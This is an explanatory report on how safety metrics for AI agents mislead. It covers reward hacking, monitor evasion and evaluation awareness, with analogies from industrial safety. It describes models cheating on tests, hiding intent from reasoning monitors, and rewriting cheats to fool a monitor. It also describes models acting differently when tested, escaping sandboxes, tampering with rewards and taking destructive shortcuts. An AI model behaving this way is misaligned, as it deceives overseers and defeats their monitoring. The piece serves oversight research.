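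Whether maximising a proxy makes things worse depends on the starting point. In one of Neth's examples, total value is the sum of happiness and beauty, and the proxy measures only happiness. Maximising the proxy leads to 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. That is a loss for a world that started with 3 units of each, a total of 6, but a slight gain for one that started with 2 units of each, a total of 4. Neth argues that the harmful case is common, because what people fail to measure usually contributes a good deal to how well things are going now. This is plausible for control measures, where careful configuration and curious staff prevent harm but are not counted in any rate.

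Neth's argument is about the long run and doesn't predict when the harm will begin. One remedy Neth considers is to optimise a proxy until things start getting worse, then stop and look for a better proxy. This requires knowing whether the true value is rising or falling, but not its exact size. When failures are rare, it takes a long time to find out. If serious failures at the invented company rose from one a month to two, the company would typically need most of a year to distinguish the change from chance, even if it detected every failure.

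## Training a model against its safety measures

Training can put far more pressure on a metric than staff can, because reinforcement learning adjusts a model after every batch of scored attempts. A developer who wants an agent to stop cheating can have a monitor read each attempt and subtract points from the score when it flags one. The model then learns whatever avoids the penalty. Leaving false alarms aside, the number of flags depends, like any enforcement count, on how often the model cheats and how much of the cheating the monitor detects. Training can reduce the number by lowering either one. For example, if a model cheats in half of its attempts and the monitor catches 90% of the cheating, the monitor flags 45% of all attempts.

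| | Attempts that cheat | Detection rate | Attempts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 90% | 45% |
| The model learns to cheat less | 5% | 90% | 4.5% |
| The model learns to cheat in ways the monitor misses | 50% | 9% | 4.5% |

The monitor's log looks the same in the last two rows. Retesting the monitor on an old set of known cheats won't distinguish the two cases, because the monitor has not changed and still catches 90% of that set. The developer needs a held-out measure, meaning a test or monitor kept out of training and tuning. For code, this could be hidden tests that honest solutions pass and cheats fail. People could also read a random sample of attempts.

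### Penalties for suspicious reasoning and answers

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. This text often reveals an intention to cheat, so developers may be tempted to penalise it. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a reasoning model on coding tasks, with and without a penalty from a monitor that read its reasoning. Without the penalty, the model learned to cheat and its reasoning usually showed it. A little training with the penalty produced more capable and better-behaved agents. With too much, the model stopped writing about its intention to cheat but still cheated at a significant rate. Zhou and Tao summarise this result in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (2026), writing that the penalty can suppress visible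 evidence faster than behaviour.

Penalties that don't depend on a model's written reasoning can fail too. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained a small Qwen model on coding problems with a loophole that let it pass without solving them. The model wrote no reasoning, and the monitor was either an AI judge that read its answers or an activation probe. The team ran each set-up ten times, and most runs with either monitor still ended in cheating. Compared with before training, the model solved slightly more problems with the judge and slightly fewer with the probe, but in both cases far fewer than when the team closed the loophole.

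A monitor's accuracy before training predicted these results poorly. The team also simulated monitors by randomly flipping some of the true labels. Simulated monitors with 70% or 90% accuracy did as well as or better than real ones that had started out at least as accurate. This is because a model can learn the patterns in a real monitor's mistakes during training, but random errors have no pattern to learn.

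A model doesn't need to fool the monitor completely. In the coding task, a cheating attempt earned 3.5 points before any penalty. With a 90% accurate monitor, Wong and colleagues put the expected reward at 0.8 points for cheating and about 1.25 for an honest attempt. Both figures fit a penalty of 3 points, which gives

**expected reward for cheating = 3.5 − 3 × detection rate**

If the false alarm rate stays the same, cheating becomes the better choice once the detection rate falls below 75%. A larger penalty would change that threshold, but Wong and colleagues found that stronger or more frequent intervention also taught evasion more often. Easier problems reduced cheating, presumably because honest work then succeeded more often. More capable judges lost less of their accuracy during training. In two other tasks, medical advice and short biographies, some redesigned monitors held cheating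 at its pre-training level. Penalties can therefore work, but developers have to test them during training to know whether they do.

### The same score, with and without control

Zhou and Tao's own experiment shows that the monitor's score may reveal little. They trained a Llama model to write code for problems with one visible test and several hidden ones. An answer counted as cheating if it passed the visible test and failed a hidden one. The monitor estimated how early in its reasoning the model settled on its final answer, because the usual cheat, writing code that fits only the visible test, is available from the start. One version of the monitor checked five points in the reasoning, and the other checked one.

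| Training | Median monitor score at the end | Answers that cheated, by run |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 1 | 98% |
| Penalty, five points checked | 0 | 16%, 88%, 94% |
| Penalty, one point checked | 0 | 9%, 13%, 93% |

All six runs with these penalties ended with a perfect median score, although half of them cheated about as much as the run with no monitor. Runs of the same version differed only in their random seed. The average score was also a poor guide to cheating, since the run that cheated most in the one-point version had the lowest average. Only the hidden tests distinguished the runs that cheated this much from the others.

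The penalty made a score of zero unusually easy to get, because it compared each attempt only with other attempts at the same problem. Three runs per version are also too few to estimate how often the penalty fails, but they do show that a developer can't infer good behaviour from the score.

A third monitor, an activation probe, failed because it was read in the wrong place. Zhou and Tao had validated it at the end of the model's code, but the training program read it after some added text, where its score was practically zero from the first step. In all three runs, the model cheated in at least 95% of its answers. The low score was a measurement error, as was the empty log of Anthropic's contractor traffic.

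### Reasoning that leaves the reward out

Keeping the monitor out of training doesn't guarantee that it stays useful. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) trained three models on three tasks without a monitor, using rewards that contradicted the instructions. In one task, the instructions set a word limit, but training rewarded answers that exceeded it. The models cheated in 87% of their answers on average, compared with 5% for copies trained with correct rewards. A monitor that read the reasoning flagged only 18% of the cheating.

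The reasoning mostly discussed the task as the instructions described it. A model might reason about staying within the word limit and then write three times as much. This isn't necessarily concealment, since nothing in training required the reasoning to mention what the reward favoured. The monitor did not see the answers, and a word count would have exposed every overlong one, so the 18% is evidence against relying on reasoning alone. Yan and Hewitt then had an AI model infer what the reward favoured and added that description to the training prompts, which raised two measures of how well the reasoning reveals cheating by an average of 24 and 42 percentage points.

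### When rewards see the reasoning by accident

Anthropic and OpenAI both try to keep written reasoning out of the reward, and both have failed. In its April 2026 risk update for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed a technical error that had let reward code read the model's reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. These episodes involved computer use through a graphical interface, office tasks, and a small set of science and engineering problems. The error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic doesn't know how much it changed the models, but considers it plausible that it had some effect on their ability to keep secrets or reason opaquely.

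The exposure was one of several faults in a system that was growing faster than staff could check it. In February, Anthropic had discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training because the model was writing notes to a "reviewer" that its tasks had never mentioned. The model was also adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. In April, the company froze changes to its production training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as exploitable rewards and broken tasks.

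Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* criticises the repeated errors. It also notes that Anthropic's case for low risk did not rely much on readable reasoning, so keeping the reasoning readable was not a top priority.

OpenAI used a new automated scanner to find that graders had read the reasoning of several of its own released models during training, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. It found that this access had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores, and that a general measure of how well monitors can use the models' reasoning had stayed fairly constant.

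Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* concludes that these findings remove about 80% of the extra concern that the accident would otherwise justify. The remaining concern is that the accident may have suppressed evidence too rare to affect an average score. The affected grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's training attempts. Suppose the model mentioned a harmful goal in 0.1% of those, and the grader marked it down each time. The grader would then have penalised these mentions in only 1.5 of every 100,000 training attempts (the review gives a figure ten times as high). The model could still learn to stop mentioning the goal, while its general score stayed the same.

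Redwood Research estimates a roughly 3% chance that the accident suppressed evidence of this kind. Even if it did, the model's reasoning would probably reveal an attempt to do damage. The developer would mainly have lost an early sign that the model had such a goal.

### Separate training, validation and test sets

The April update uses "Goodharting" for a particular kind of overfitting, in which a model learns to do well on an alignment evaluation without behaving better in comparable situations. To avoid it, Anthropic borrows a standard practice from machine learning and keeps three kinds of material apart:

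| Set | What it contains | What staff do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Test | Monitoring during training, alignment audits and monitoring of real use | Look for problems, without training or tuning against it |
| Validation | A simple, fixed evaluation that recreates a problem they have found | Compare possible fixes |
| Training | Data that differs from both of the others | Change the model |

Early versions of Mythos Preview, for example, sometimes gave themselves extra permissions or took destructive shortcuts during internal use. Anthropic added training environments that penalised such behaviour, and did not repeatedly check the results against its evaluations while developing them. It also avoided copying the situations where staff had seen the problem, so any improvement in those situations would have to come from the model generalising. The new environments did not reward the model for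 finishing the task, since such a reward might have taught it to do the same things covertly.

Anthropic also tested a key part of the monitoring it uses during training. For about 90% of a set of realistic cheats, the monitor caught the cheat often enough to rate it as a severe problem. Staff then took transcripts of cheats that the monitor reliably caught and asked Mythos Preview to rewrite them to look less suspicious.

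| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Original cheats | About 90% rated severe |
| One rewrite of each detected cheat | Detection rates fell by 1% to 60%, but every cheat stayed above the severity threshold |
| Up to 50 rewrites, with the monitor's reasoning visible between rounds | About 40% of the cheats fell below the threshold |

If the rewritten cheats were typical of all those the monitor had caught, the monitor would rate only about 54% of the original set as severe after the repeated rewriting. Anthropic considers the third test unrealistically adversarial because it does not train against this monitor. This is reasonable as far as direct training goes, because the model normally gets no feedback from the monitor and has no chance to try 50 versions.

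The monitor's findings still influence the model through the people who act on them. Suppose a model has 100 bad habits, of which the monitor can detect 80. Staff fix 90% of the detectable ones, and the fixes don't carry over to the others. The monitor's count falls by 90%, from 80 to 8, but the total falls by only 72%, from 100 to 28. The monitor's detection rate drops from 80% to 29% because the fixes removed only habits it could detect. The model is much safer than before, and nobody has taught it to hide anything.

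Repeatedly fixing a model in response to a measure is thus a weaker form of the same pressure. Anthropic largely accepts this, and the update warns that frequent iteration against evaluations can cause overfitting much as direct training does. The company says its staff look for the root cause of subtle problems before fixing them, which leaves less room for fixes that only improve the score. A fix for blackmail by agents, for example, took several months and used data very different from the evaluation. The company has also left some problems unfixed, such as unwanted whistleblowing, because it had not investigated their causes well enough. These practices make overfitting slower and less likely, but each fix that starts from a held-out measure makes that measure a little less independent of training.

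A monitor can also affect what a model learns without an explicit penalty. If the monitor stops a run before the agent finishes, the agent may miss its reward, which teaches it to avoid being stopped. Anthropic has since added a classifier for escape attempts to its higher-risk training environments, and says it modified the classifier to avoid encouraging evasion.

### Evaluation awareness

A model can also improve its results by behaving well only when it thinks someone is checking. Evaluation awareness means that a model recognises it is being tested, whether or not it says so. Such suspicion complicated the results of Siren, Anthropic's sandbox test.

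Researchers measure a model's awareness of being tested in two main ways, which *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) calls unprompted and prompted awareness. To measure unprompted awareness, a judge searches the model's reasoning and answers for remarks about being in a test. This gives a lower bound, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. To measure prompted awareness, researchers ask the model to tell test transcripts from real ones. This is probably closer to an upper bound, according to *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026), since a model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it otherwise.

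A fall in stated awareness is therefore hard to interpret. Forkast, a news site, reports that Apollo Research found stated awareness in 43% of samples from a version of GPT-5.5 and 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol. The newer model may suspect tests less often, or it may write about its suspicions less often.

Let *s* be the share of test runs in which the model recognises the test. The violation rate that testers measure is

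**measured rate = *s* × rate when aware + (1 − *s*) × rate when unaware**

Suppose a model breaks the rules in 1% of the runs that it recognises as tests and in 10% of all other runs. If it recognises 20% of the tests, the rate of rule-breaking measured across all tests is 8.2%. If a later version recognises 80% of them, the measured rate falls to 2.8%. Both versions still break the rules in 10% of runs in ordinary work, assuming they don't mistake it for a test.

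### How much awareness could explain

This problem affects the best-known attempt to train covert behaviour out of a model. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI trained models to reason about written rules against covert actions, such as secretly breaking a restriction. In tests that differed from the training, the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 fell from 13% to 0.4%. However, the models' reasoning often mentioned that the situation might be a test. In a talk titled *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), Hobbhahn, who co-wrote the study, explains that covert behaviour increased when the researchers removed this awareness and decreased when they added it.

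Awareness affects the rate, but it could explain the whole fall only if the model recognised nearly every test. Suppose the trained model never acts covertly when it recognises a test, and otherwise does so in 13% of runs, as it did before training. For the measured rate to reach 0.4%, the model would have to recognise 97% of the tests (1 − 0.4 ÷ 13). If it recognised half of them, awareness would account for a fall to 6.5%, and the rest of the improvement would be real. Models usually state that they are being tested in far fewer than 97% of tests, but they can recognise more when asked, so neither measure shows how much of the fall was real.

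The two organisations have since looked into where this awareness comes from. Schoen and Nitishinskaya's follow-up for OpenAI, *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), examined o3 before it had any safety training. Stated awareness in alignment tests rose from 2% to 20.6% while the model trained on tasks meant only to make it more capable. Metagaming, a wider category, also increased. The post uses this term for any reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the story of the task, such as whether hidden tests will catch a shortcut.

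Metagaming did not always accompany better behaviour. The table compares o3 at the end of its capability training with the version OpenAI released, which had gone through ordinary safety training but not the special training against covert actions.

| Test | Metagaming | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifying logs under pressure | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |
| Deliberately underperforming on questions | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |

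OpenAI could not yet tell whether the apparent success in the first row came from the model acting well for good reasons or from it learning to leave its thoughts about grading unwritten. The post also supports the objection to repeated fixes. It points out that developers turn misbehaviour caught in real use into new tests and then improve their models on those tests, which may keep selecting for models that track who is watching.

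A second follow-up does not rely on what the model writes. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, trained two copies of a model on invented documents about what its graders reward. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards a certain behaviour and another authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, wants the opposite. The other copy's documents reverse the two. If each copy then shows more of the behaviour its grader supposedly rewards than the other copy does, the model is following the grader.

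An early version of o3 changed its behaviour little, but the honesty of a late version, still without safety training, depended heavily on whether it believed that graders rewarded honesty or finishing the task at any cost. To check the method, Højmark and colleagues applied it to a different model that others had trained to cheat. Its two copies differed by 86 percentage points on a question of coding style, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The o3 results can't be carried over to released models, which do have safety training, but they show that a model can behave honestly in a test for a reason that would no longer apply without a grader.

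Anthropic suppressed the internal signals linked to evaluation awareness in Mythos Preview. Some misbehaviour increased modestly, mainly cooperation with harmful instructions, while deception and power-seeking changed little. These results are reassuring if the method removes awareness, but Anthropic has no direct evidence that the method would reliably expose a model that behaves well only in tests. The company relies mainly on monitored internal use, where the work is real.

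### More realistic tests

Developers can also make tests harder to recognise. In many alignment audits, one AI model invents a scenario and plays both the user and the computer system for the model under test. Ahlqvist's team had the inventing model write several versions of each step, and another copy of the tested model criticised them and chose the one that looked most like real use. The team then showed the tested model pairs of transcripts, one from an audit and one from real use, and asked which was more realistic. A score of 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart.

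The audits' score rose from 10% to 26% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 2% to 7% for Claude Opus 4.8. The audits are therefore more realistic but still easy to recognise. Part of the gain may be specific to the judge, since the same model helped choose the steps and scored the result.

The extra realism exposed new behaviour. Sonnet 4.6 went along with harmful requests that arrived inside routine work, although it had refused when the harm was explicit in the original audits. Realism also made the audits drift from what they were meant to test, especially with GPT-5.5. Ahlqvist and colleagues also found that using the extra computing for longer audits drew out more misbehaviour but made the audits less realistic.

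OpenAI has tried starting from real conversations instead. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply. Tests built this way gave GPT-5.2 far fewer clues:

| Measure of awareness | Ordinary tests | Real conversations |
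|---|---|---|
| Recognised as a test when asked | 98.9% to 100% | 5.4% |
| Stated awareness of an alignment test | 1.2% to 26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |
| Metagaming | 0.84% to 76% | 0.12% |

On all three measures, the replayed conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of the real ones. They also helped to predict behaviour after release. Among kinds of forbidden content whose rate changed by at least half, the replays predicted the direction of change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. For GPT-5.4, however, the replays did no better overall than assuming that nothing would change from the previous model. The largest error was for a form of cheating in which the model used a web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the real rate was 35.2.

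Agent runs are harder to replay because they depend on files and services that have since changed. Williams and colleagues had another AI model simulate the responses from the agent's tools, giving it the original run, a copy of the code and read-only access to some services. A judge comparing simulated runs with real ones picked the simulated run as real 49.5% of the time, up from 11.6% without these aids.

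A replay of old conversations is only a sample, so it can easily miss the rarest failures. It also contains few situations in which a new model could use abilities its predecessor lacked. For the gravest risks, developers have to invent the scenario, and the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* warns that some awareness of being tested may be unavoidable in such cases. A model has good reason to suspect a test if nobody yet gives models such high-stakes work.

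## When organisations manage to the number

A metric can improve even if the model stays the same, because the people who run agents also decide how to measure them. They may change the measurement for a good reason and without intending to deceive anyone.

### A stricter alert threshold

Suppose the invented company's reviewers complain about false alarms, so the company raises the minimum score that triggers an alert. The false alarm rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, and the detection rate falls from 90% to 50%.

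| Monthly figure | Old threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 10,089 | 1,050 |
| False alarms | 9,999 | 1,000 |
| Precision | 0.9% | 4.8% |
| Runs classified correctly | 99.0% | 99.9% |
| Violations flagged | 90 | 50 |
| Violations missed | 10 | 50 |

The first four rows improve. A manager who mistakes the number of flagged violations for the number that occurred will also think that misbehaviour has fallen by 44%. The last row gets worse, but the company can't calculate it from its own logs because nobody flagged the runs it covers.

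The stricter threshold may still be the right choice. With it, reviewers who read 50 randomly chosen alerts a week would find about ten real violations a month instead of two. They would find more with the old threshold only if they could read over 5,600 alerts a month. But if an alert also blocks the run automatically, the stricter threshold lets 40 more violations through every month. The company is gaming the metric if it announces the drop in alerts but leaves out the drop in detection.

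A better monitor can also make the numbers look worse. Anthropic's April 2026 risk update reports that when the company let one of its monitors reason before giving a verdict, the share of internal traffic it flagged rose from 0.3% to 1%. Its detection rate rose on nine of 14 tests, in one case from 70% to 93%, and fell on three. A team with a target for fewer flags would have had a reason to reject this monitor.

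Anthropic then used a second filter to discard 95% of the monitor's flags. To test the filter, staff planted five suspicious transcripts in a day's traffic, and four reached the end of the process. With only five, the true rate could be anywhere from about 28% to over 99%. The company acknowledged that it regularly updated its filters without checking how this affected detection. Any of those updates could have had the same effect as a stricter threshold without anyone noticing.

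### Four other ways to improve a metric

An incident disappears from a count when someone files it under another heading. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), the official investigation of the disaster at BP's Texas City oil refinery, identified eight earlier incidents involving the same venting system. Staff had recorded five as environmental releases and had not entered the other three in any BP database. BP investigated only two of the eight as safety incidents.

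Narrowing a rule has a similar effect, and a filter can narrow a rule in practice without changing its wording. Anthropic's monitor flagged two incidents in which Claude Mythos Preview accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs, but the second filter did not pass them on to reviewers. Anthropic thinks this was probably because the filter focused on the most serious risks, and says it would have liked to see both.

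A company can also choose an easier test. In the April update, the same monitor caught 87% of attacks in one version of a benchmark, 63% in a second and 32% in a third. It caught almost none of the attacks that used the best strategy a human tester devised. A company could truthfully advertise only the 87%. Anthropic published all of these figures and noted that the version that produced the 32% was less like its real monitoring.

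Finally, reviewers can dismiss flags. By spring 2026, flaws in Anthropic's training environments were appearing faster than staff could filter out or fix them, and a person had to rule on every environment that the automated checks flagged. Anthropic disclosed in August that reviewers had wrongly dismissed some of these flags as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. The company did not say how many flags were wrongly dismissed, but it is now tightening the criteria for dismissing them.

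Wrong dismissals also make the monitor look less precise than it is. Suppose a monitor flags 100 environments, of which 60 are flawed, and hurried reviewers dismiss 30 of those 60. The monitor's measured precision is then 30% instead of 60%, which gives its developers an apparent reason to make it flag less.

Flawed environments can do serious damage in large numbers. The Claude variant that Anthropic deliberately trained to cheat practised on 80 real environments that earlier models had exploited or that reviewers had found exploitable. It broke out of its sandbox, tampered with its own reward and, in simulations, attacked outside systems. A normal training run also contains many sound environments, so the experiment doesn't show how much harm a few wrong dismissals would do.

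### Texas City

On 23 March 2005, workers at the Texas City refinery restarted a tower after maintenance and pumped flammable liquid into it for over three hours without letting any out. The tower overflowed, and the escaping vapour exploded, killing 15 people and injuring another 180. Sixteen minutes before the explosion, the liquid in the tower was 48 metres deep, but the control system showed 2.4 metres.

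The refinery's safety metrics were misleading too. BP mainly measured and rewarded personal safety, which concerns accidents such as falls. Preventing fires, explosions and chemical releases is a separate discipline, process safety. In July 2004 the refinery's managers told a visiting BP executive that its injury rate was its "best ever". But between 2002 and 2004 the number of times equipment lost its contents rose 52%, from 399 to 607 a year. BP recorded this figure but did not use it to manage the refinery.

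According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, senior managers considered intervening at Texas City but did not act because injury rates had improved. But workers surveyed shortly before the disaster described managers as "too worried about seat belts" and not worried enough about catastrophic accidents.

Bonuses made the imbalance worse, as economic theory predicts when only some tasks are paid for. The refinery completed 95% of its process safety tasks on schedule in 2002 and 79% in 2004. The process safety manager said the rate had fallen since 2003, when it stopped counting towards bonuses. Paying for the metric had therefore kept the completion rate up, although that rate doesn't measure how well staff did the work.

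An independent panel concluded that BP had mistaken improving injury rates for evidence of acceptable process safety at its US refineries, as CBS News reported. The U.S. Department of Energy (2007) called the result a false sense of confidence. Official investigators also blamed budget cuts, neglected equipment and poor training for the explosion. The injury rate did not cause the explosion, but it gave managers a reason to think that these problems were under control.

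OSHA, the US agency for workplace safety, relied on the same number. It concentrated on inspecting sites with high injury rates, so it gave less attention to rare catastrophes. After the explosion, it found 301 violations of the most serious class at the refinery.

### How little an injury rate says

The usual safety measure in American industry is the total recordable incident rate (TRIR), the number of injuries and illnesses needing more than first aid per 200,000 hours worked, or about a year's work for 100 people. Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues (2020), in *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance*, analysed monthly records from ten construction companies and concluded that the rate was 96% to 98% random. A company's past rate predicted its future rate reasonably well only with at least 100 months of data.

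Recordable injuries are rare, so the rate is imprecise. One injury in 200,000 hours of work gives a rate of 1.0, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.18 to 5.66. A company would need about 300 million hours of work to justify reporting that rate to one decimal place. Hallowell and colleagues warn that companies that use the rate to evaluate performance are probably rewarding chance.

The invented company would make this mistake if it paid a bonus whenever the monthly number of serious violations fell by at least 10%. If the true average stayed at 100 a month and violations occurred independently, the company would pay the bonus in about one month in four even though nothing had improved.

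Hallowell and colleagues also found no association between the injury rate and deaths. This finding is weaker than the one about randomness, because deaths are so rare that a moderate association could go unnoticed in ten companies' records. Still, a company that uses its injury rate to judge its risk of fatal accidents needs some evidence that the two are connected.

### Leading and lagging indicators

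A lagging indicator records things that have already gone wrong, such as injuries and near misses. A leading indicator records whether protective work is happening, such as whether staff complete inspections on time. The Chemical Safety Board recommends using both, and repeats the common comparison of relying on lagging indicators alone to driving with only the rear-view mirror.

The same division works for agents:

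| Control measure | Leading indicator | Lagging indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Share of tests in which staff verified the network settings beforehand | Escapes |
| Monitor | Share of planted violations that it flags | Violations that people discover without its help |
| Checks on training environments | Share of flagged environments repaired before further use | Cheating that a model learned from a flawed environment |

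Anthropic now asks outside testers to verify a sandbox's configuration before every cybersecurity evaluation, and to confirm that the task can be solved. A record of those checks could have revealed the open network behind Anthropic's 2026 incidents before any model used it. A count of escapes could not have done so, because the models could use the open network without escaping the sandbox.

Staff can also game leading indicators. At Texas City, they ticked off steps they had not completed in the start-up procedure and marked an outdated version of the procedure as current. They also approved the position of the office trailers without significant analysis of the danger. A company that counts completed checks therefore needs someone to repeat a few of them.

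Researchers are also trying to replace the injury rate. *Alternatives to TRIR*, a reading list from CSRA, the research alliance behind the 2020 study, includes papers on assessing controls for high-energy hazards and on a lagging indicator based on severity. Both approaches give more weight to dangers that can kill people.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

An AI company can make BP's mistake if it reduces common, minor violations and assumes that the risk of a catastrophe has fallen too. An agent that stops leaving files in the wrong folder may be no less likely to attack another company's systems.

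However, minor and severe misbehaviour may be more closely related in AI models than in refineries, where a worker's fall and an overfilled tower usually have different causes. Anthropic's experiment with 80 flawed environments suggests that learning to cheat on ordinary tasks can lead a model to much worse behaviour. If so, a company has more reason to investigate minor cheating than Hallowell's injury results would suggest.

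AI developers have an advantage over refinery operators because they can simulate a dangerous situation thousands of times without hurting anyone. But a model, unlike a refinery tower, might recognise an inspection and behave differently during it. An agent's violations are also easier to overlook than injuries. An injured worker usually knows about the injury, whereas two of the organisations that Claude models broke into had noticed nothing when Anthropic contacted them.

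### Fixed triggers in company frameworks

AI companies publish safety frameworks that require them to take stated precautions if a model reaches a stated capability threshold. The main advantage is accountability, because the company commits itself before it knows which product a threshold will delay, and outsiders can compare what it promised with what it does.

thezvi wants companies to honour their thresholds even when crossing one seems harmless, because a company in a hurry to release a model will find reasons why the case should not count. thezvi doesn't object to every revision, since a company that could never relax a rule would avoid making strict ones. But a company should need much better evidence than it does now to change a rule, especially while a decision is pending.

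Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows how hard it is to choose a number. The threshold is met when automation doubles the pace of AI progress, which nobody can observe directly. One of the company's proxies is CoBench, which tests whether a model can find the causes of problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved. Anthropic thinks a model that scored 85% could fully substitute for its research staff. Its unreleased Model 2 scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Claude Mythos 5.

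CoBench leaves out the problems that Mythos Preview could already solve reliably. This helps distinguish between strong models, but it also lowers their scores. If CoBench left out as many problems as it kept, and Model 2 solved 98% of the omitted ones, Model 2 would score about 80% on the full set. A harder test therefore helps an organisation keep its model below a capability threshold, whereas an easier test helps it report a low violation rate.

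Thresholds can also change between reports. According to thezvi, the August 2026 *Risk Report* reworded several, and the one for novel biological weapons now depends only on whether a model can substitute for scarce human experts. thezvi accepts this as the main scenario but worries that the company will overlook other ways a model could help.

Critics of fixed triggers can cite a case where judgement was more cautious than the formal analysis. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* notes that the company raised its rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", while acknowledging that its own arguments probably still supported "very low". Applying those arguments mechanically would have left the rating unchanged. But a company free to use its judgement could also lower a rating, and thezvi observes that no strict definition separates "very low", "low" and "medium". Outsiders therefore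 have little basis for challenging a change either way.

*AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes relying much more on fixed numbers. Under the proposal, which no government has adopted, each use of an AI system would be scored from 0 to 100 on risk, alignment, effects on third parties, control and auditability. A regulator would approve the use only if every score reached its minimum, so a good score for auditability could not make up for a poor one for control. Each version of the rules would also be recorded, making it harder to change them after seeing a result. The scores would still depend on the tests used to produce them, and developers would have a strong incentive to look for tests that are easy to pass.

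Chance alone can get an unsafe agent past a fixed limit. Suppose a rule allows a violation rate of at most 1% in a test of 200 runs. An agent with a true rate of 2% has a 24% chance of passing. If the developer may repeat the test up to five times and submit the best result, the chance rises to 74%.

Saparning's remedy for high-risk uses is to require the pessimistic end of the confidence interval to meet the limit. By the rule of three, the agent would then need about 300 runs without a single violation. An agent with a true violation rate of 2% would pass only about 0.2% of the time, or about 1% if given five attempts. But the stricter rule would also reject many acceptable agents. An agent with a true rate of 0.5% would fail the 300-run test about 78% of the time.

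### What California and the EU ask for

California's SB 53, the first US state law specifically on the safety of the most advanced AI models, took effect on 1 January 2026. According to a summary by the law firm Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), developers of these models must publish safety frameworks and transparency reports and share their assessments of catastrophic risk. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to a digest for the California Legislature.

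The law sets no maximum violation rate or minimum detection rate. While it was still a bill, a committee added a requirement to publish capability thresholds and disclose when a model exceeds them, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. Those thresholds would appear in the developers' own safety protocols, so the state would learn whether a company had exceeded its thresholds but would not set them.

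The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, takes a similar approach. Signatories that develop the most capable models agree to define measurable tiers of risk in advance, explain which level they consider acceptable, and report serious incidents. The code doesn't set a common violation rate or detection rate either.

SB 53 uses a fixed number to decide which companies have the fullest duties. According to a later analysis for the California Assembly, developers with revenue below $500 million owe a less demanding transparency report. An earlier version of the bill set its revenue threshold at $100 million. Revenue is easy to audit and hard to disguise, but it measures a company's size, not the danger of its models. In the text of the law, *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature acknowledges that smaller companies' models may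 pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that this may require further legislation.

According to the later analysis, lawmakers narrowed some categories of critical safety incident to those that cause harm. This makes the duty to report clearer, and a developer that searches hard for near misses doesn't get a worse official record than one that never looks. But it also makes those categories purely lagging indicators. Under such a rule, the Texas City refinery would not have had to report an earlier release from its venting system if nobody had been hurt.

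## Combining metrics so that they stay informative

Before any harmful incident occurs, a company can find out how much its monitor misses by planting violations among its ordinary runs and counting how many the monitor flags.

### Planted violations

If the invented company plants 200 violations in a month and the monitor flags 170, the estimated detection rate is 85%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 79% to 89%. To measure the whole system, the company has to send the planted violations through every later filter and then to reviewers who don't know which cases are real. It also needs a private list of the planted violations so that it can subtract them from its violation count. If there are 100 real violations a month, failing to subtract the planted ones could roughly triple the count.

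The interval allows for chance in a sample of 200, but not for differences between planted violations and real ones. The 170 detections might break down like this:

| Planted violation | Number planted | Number flagged | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent uses a password that nobody gave it | 100 | 98 | 98% |
| Agent sends data to an outside address | 60 | 56 | 93% |
| Agent skips a security check and reports that it passed | 40 | 16 | 40% |

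The 85% depends on the mix of violations that staff chose. If 70% of real violations are skipped checks, 20% involve passwords and 10% involve data, the monitor catches only about 57% of them.

Planted violations can also be too easy to catch. One of Anthropic's monitors missed Claude Mythos 5's incident in a replay because it accepted the model's claims that it was in a simulation. Testing the monitor on a planted violation with the same actions but without those claims would have greatly overstated how well it worked.

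Planted violations also cover only familiar kinds of misbehaviour, as do most published benchmarks. Yu and colleagues found that 81% of the benchmarks they reviewed tested only known risks with predefined triggers, and only 34% stated which risks they left out. A company that publishes a detection rate can at least list the kinds of violation it planted.

### Random audits

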